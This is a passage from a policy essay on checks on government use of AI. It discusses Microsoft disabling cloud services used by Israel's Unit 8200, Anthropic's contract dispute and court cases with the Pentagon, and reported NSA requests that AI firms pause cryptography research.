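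The best precedent is Congress's decision in 2003 to cut off money for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research programme that aimed to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal records. A classified part of the same law let some of the work continue for foreign intelligence. National Journal, a Washington magazine, reported in 2006 that two of the main projects had moved to a research office at the NSA's headquarters under new names. Because defunding one programme did not end the work, a condition on compute should apply to every agency's spending and to contractors' costs. It still would not cover a model that a company had trained with its own money.

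Staff are often the first to know that an agency is ignoring a rule. Since 1998, American intelligence employees and contractors have had a legal way to take an "urgent concern" to Congress. They file a complaint with an inspector general, who judges whether it is credible and sends it to the agency's head. The head then has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.

In August 2019 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies found a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine urgent and credible. The acting director of national intelligence took advice from the Justice Department and withheld the complaint from Congress. Congress received it several weeks later, after public pressure, and Trump dismissed the inspector general the following spring. A compute law could state that an unregistered training run is always an urgent concern, and let staff report one directly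 to the office that keeps the register.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Agencies buy most of their AI computing and many of their models from companies, which can refuse to supply them, as Microsoft did in 2025. That August, The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, which collects signals intelligence for Israel, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The archive covered millions of calls, and much of it was in a data centre in the Netherlands.

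Microsoft opened a review. It said it did not read the customer's data, but that its business records supported parts of the story, including the use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. On 25 September it announced that it had disabled some services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, because its terms do not allow mass surveillance of civilians. Its other work for the Israeli military continued.

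By then, the Guardian reported, Unit 8200 had already moved the data out of the Netherlands, within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft's withdrawal of the service therefore did not stop the surveillance. Israel had also prepared for such refusals. Its 2021 contract with Google and Amazon reportedly bars both companies from cutting off its access, even if Israel breaks their normal terms of service.

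Microsoft could act because it ran the computers. It had records of how much storage and AI its customer used, and it could turn the services off. A company that sells chips or a copy of a model usually has no such records and can't turn the product off.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The contract between Anthropic and the US defence department was a weaker restraint. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model. The government version of Claude gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic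 had no access to the scores.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to use a model only in lawful ways protects people less than it appears to.

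Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. According to the undisputed account in the court's order, Hegseth said that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none had ever raised such concerns. He threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's 2023 reporting order, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

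Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and in March the Pentagon formally applied the label and gave its staff up to 180 days to remove Claude. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. The government had suggested that Anthropic might have back-door access to Claude inside military systems but later abandoned most of that argument, and the court found that Anthropic had no such access.

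On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The majority held that a supply chain risk exists if anyone might manipulate a product in a way that denies the government use of the product's functions, whatever the motive. Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch, but the judges answered that it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber".

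Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering sabotage and deception. She warned that Anthropic's likely replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked the full court to rehear the case. It wrote that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former American officials from both parties supported the request, Vincent (2026) reported in the trade publication DefenseScoop.

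As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Meanwhile, the label under the 2018 law remains in force, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

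The appeals court's reasoning could also affect hardware controls. If the Pentagon bought chips with a limit on training runs, and the chipmaker or a foreign body could tighten that limit, either one could deny the government some of the chips' functions. That fits the majority's definition of a supply chain risk, however good the reasons for tightening the limit. The Pentagon could exclude those chips and buy others without the limit. Congress could prevent this by requiring the limit in a statute that overrode the 2018 law.

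### When a refusal works

A supplier's refusal restrains a state only while the state has no good substitute and cannot force the supplier to cooperate. Both states had substitutes in these disputes. Unit 8200 reportedly turned to another cloud company, and Hegseth could name other vendors, at least some of which would presumably accept his terms. Anyone can also download a capable open model, which no company can withdraw afterwards.

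Even if a government follows Davidson and colleagues' advice to use several suppliers, the country should not rely on those suppliers to restrain the government. It therefore needs legal limits that apply whichever company wins the contract.

A supplier's refusal carries more weight when its product would take years to replace. Nvidia's chips are harder to replace than a chatbot, so a chipmaker would have more bargaining power than Anthropic had. But a government also has the strongest reason to compel a company whose product has no substitute. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills because no statute allowed it. With an AI company, the government could invoke the Defense Production Act, but no court has decided whether that law could force the company to remove restrictions from a model.

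A supplier's refusal can still make things harder for an agency. The Pentagon had to spend months removing Claude, and the lawsuits made the Pentagon's demands public. A secret agency might prefer to avoid both. But refusing also does the supplier serious harm, and a company with shareholders may not want to do it again.

### When the agency sets the limits

In December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA had itself sought to restrict AI companies, asking OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. The story relied on unnamed sources, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's research chief had reportedly told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that could break encryption, but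 it is unclear whether this was a response to the NSA.

There was good reason for caution. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken the encryption that protects the internet but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Officials feared that China might steal the work.

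On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). VandeHei, however, describes something broader than one request. He writes that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and approves of it.

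The arrangement resembles a classified register, except that the intelligence agency does the inspecting. A company could refuse a request it disliked, since nobody has reported a legal order behind the one on cryptography. But it would be aware of Anthropic's dispute with Washington in February. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites that dispute as evidence that Washington will use economic coercion at home to control advanced AI.

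The pause would not apply to the NSA. Faisal says the Times also reported that the agency had spent months using AI to test cryptographic standards and had closely guarded the results. The NSA could use a newly discovered weakness for defence or for spying. If the companies stopped and the agency continued, its lead would grow. Congress could require the NSA to record requests for such pauses in a classified register, alongside its own work on the same problem, so that at least one office outside the executive could compare the two.
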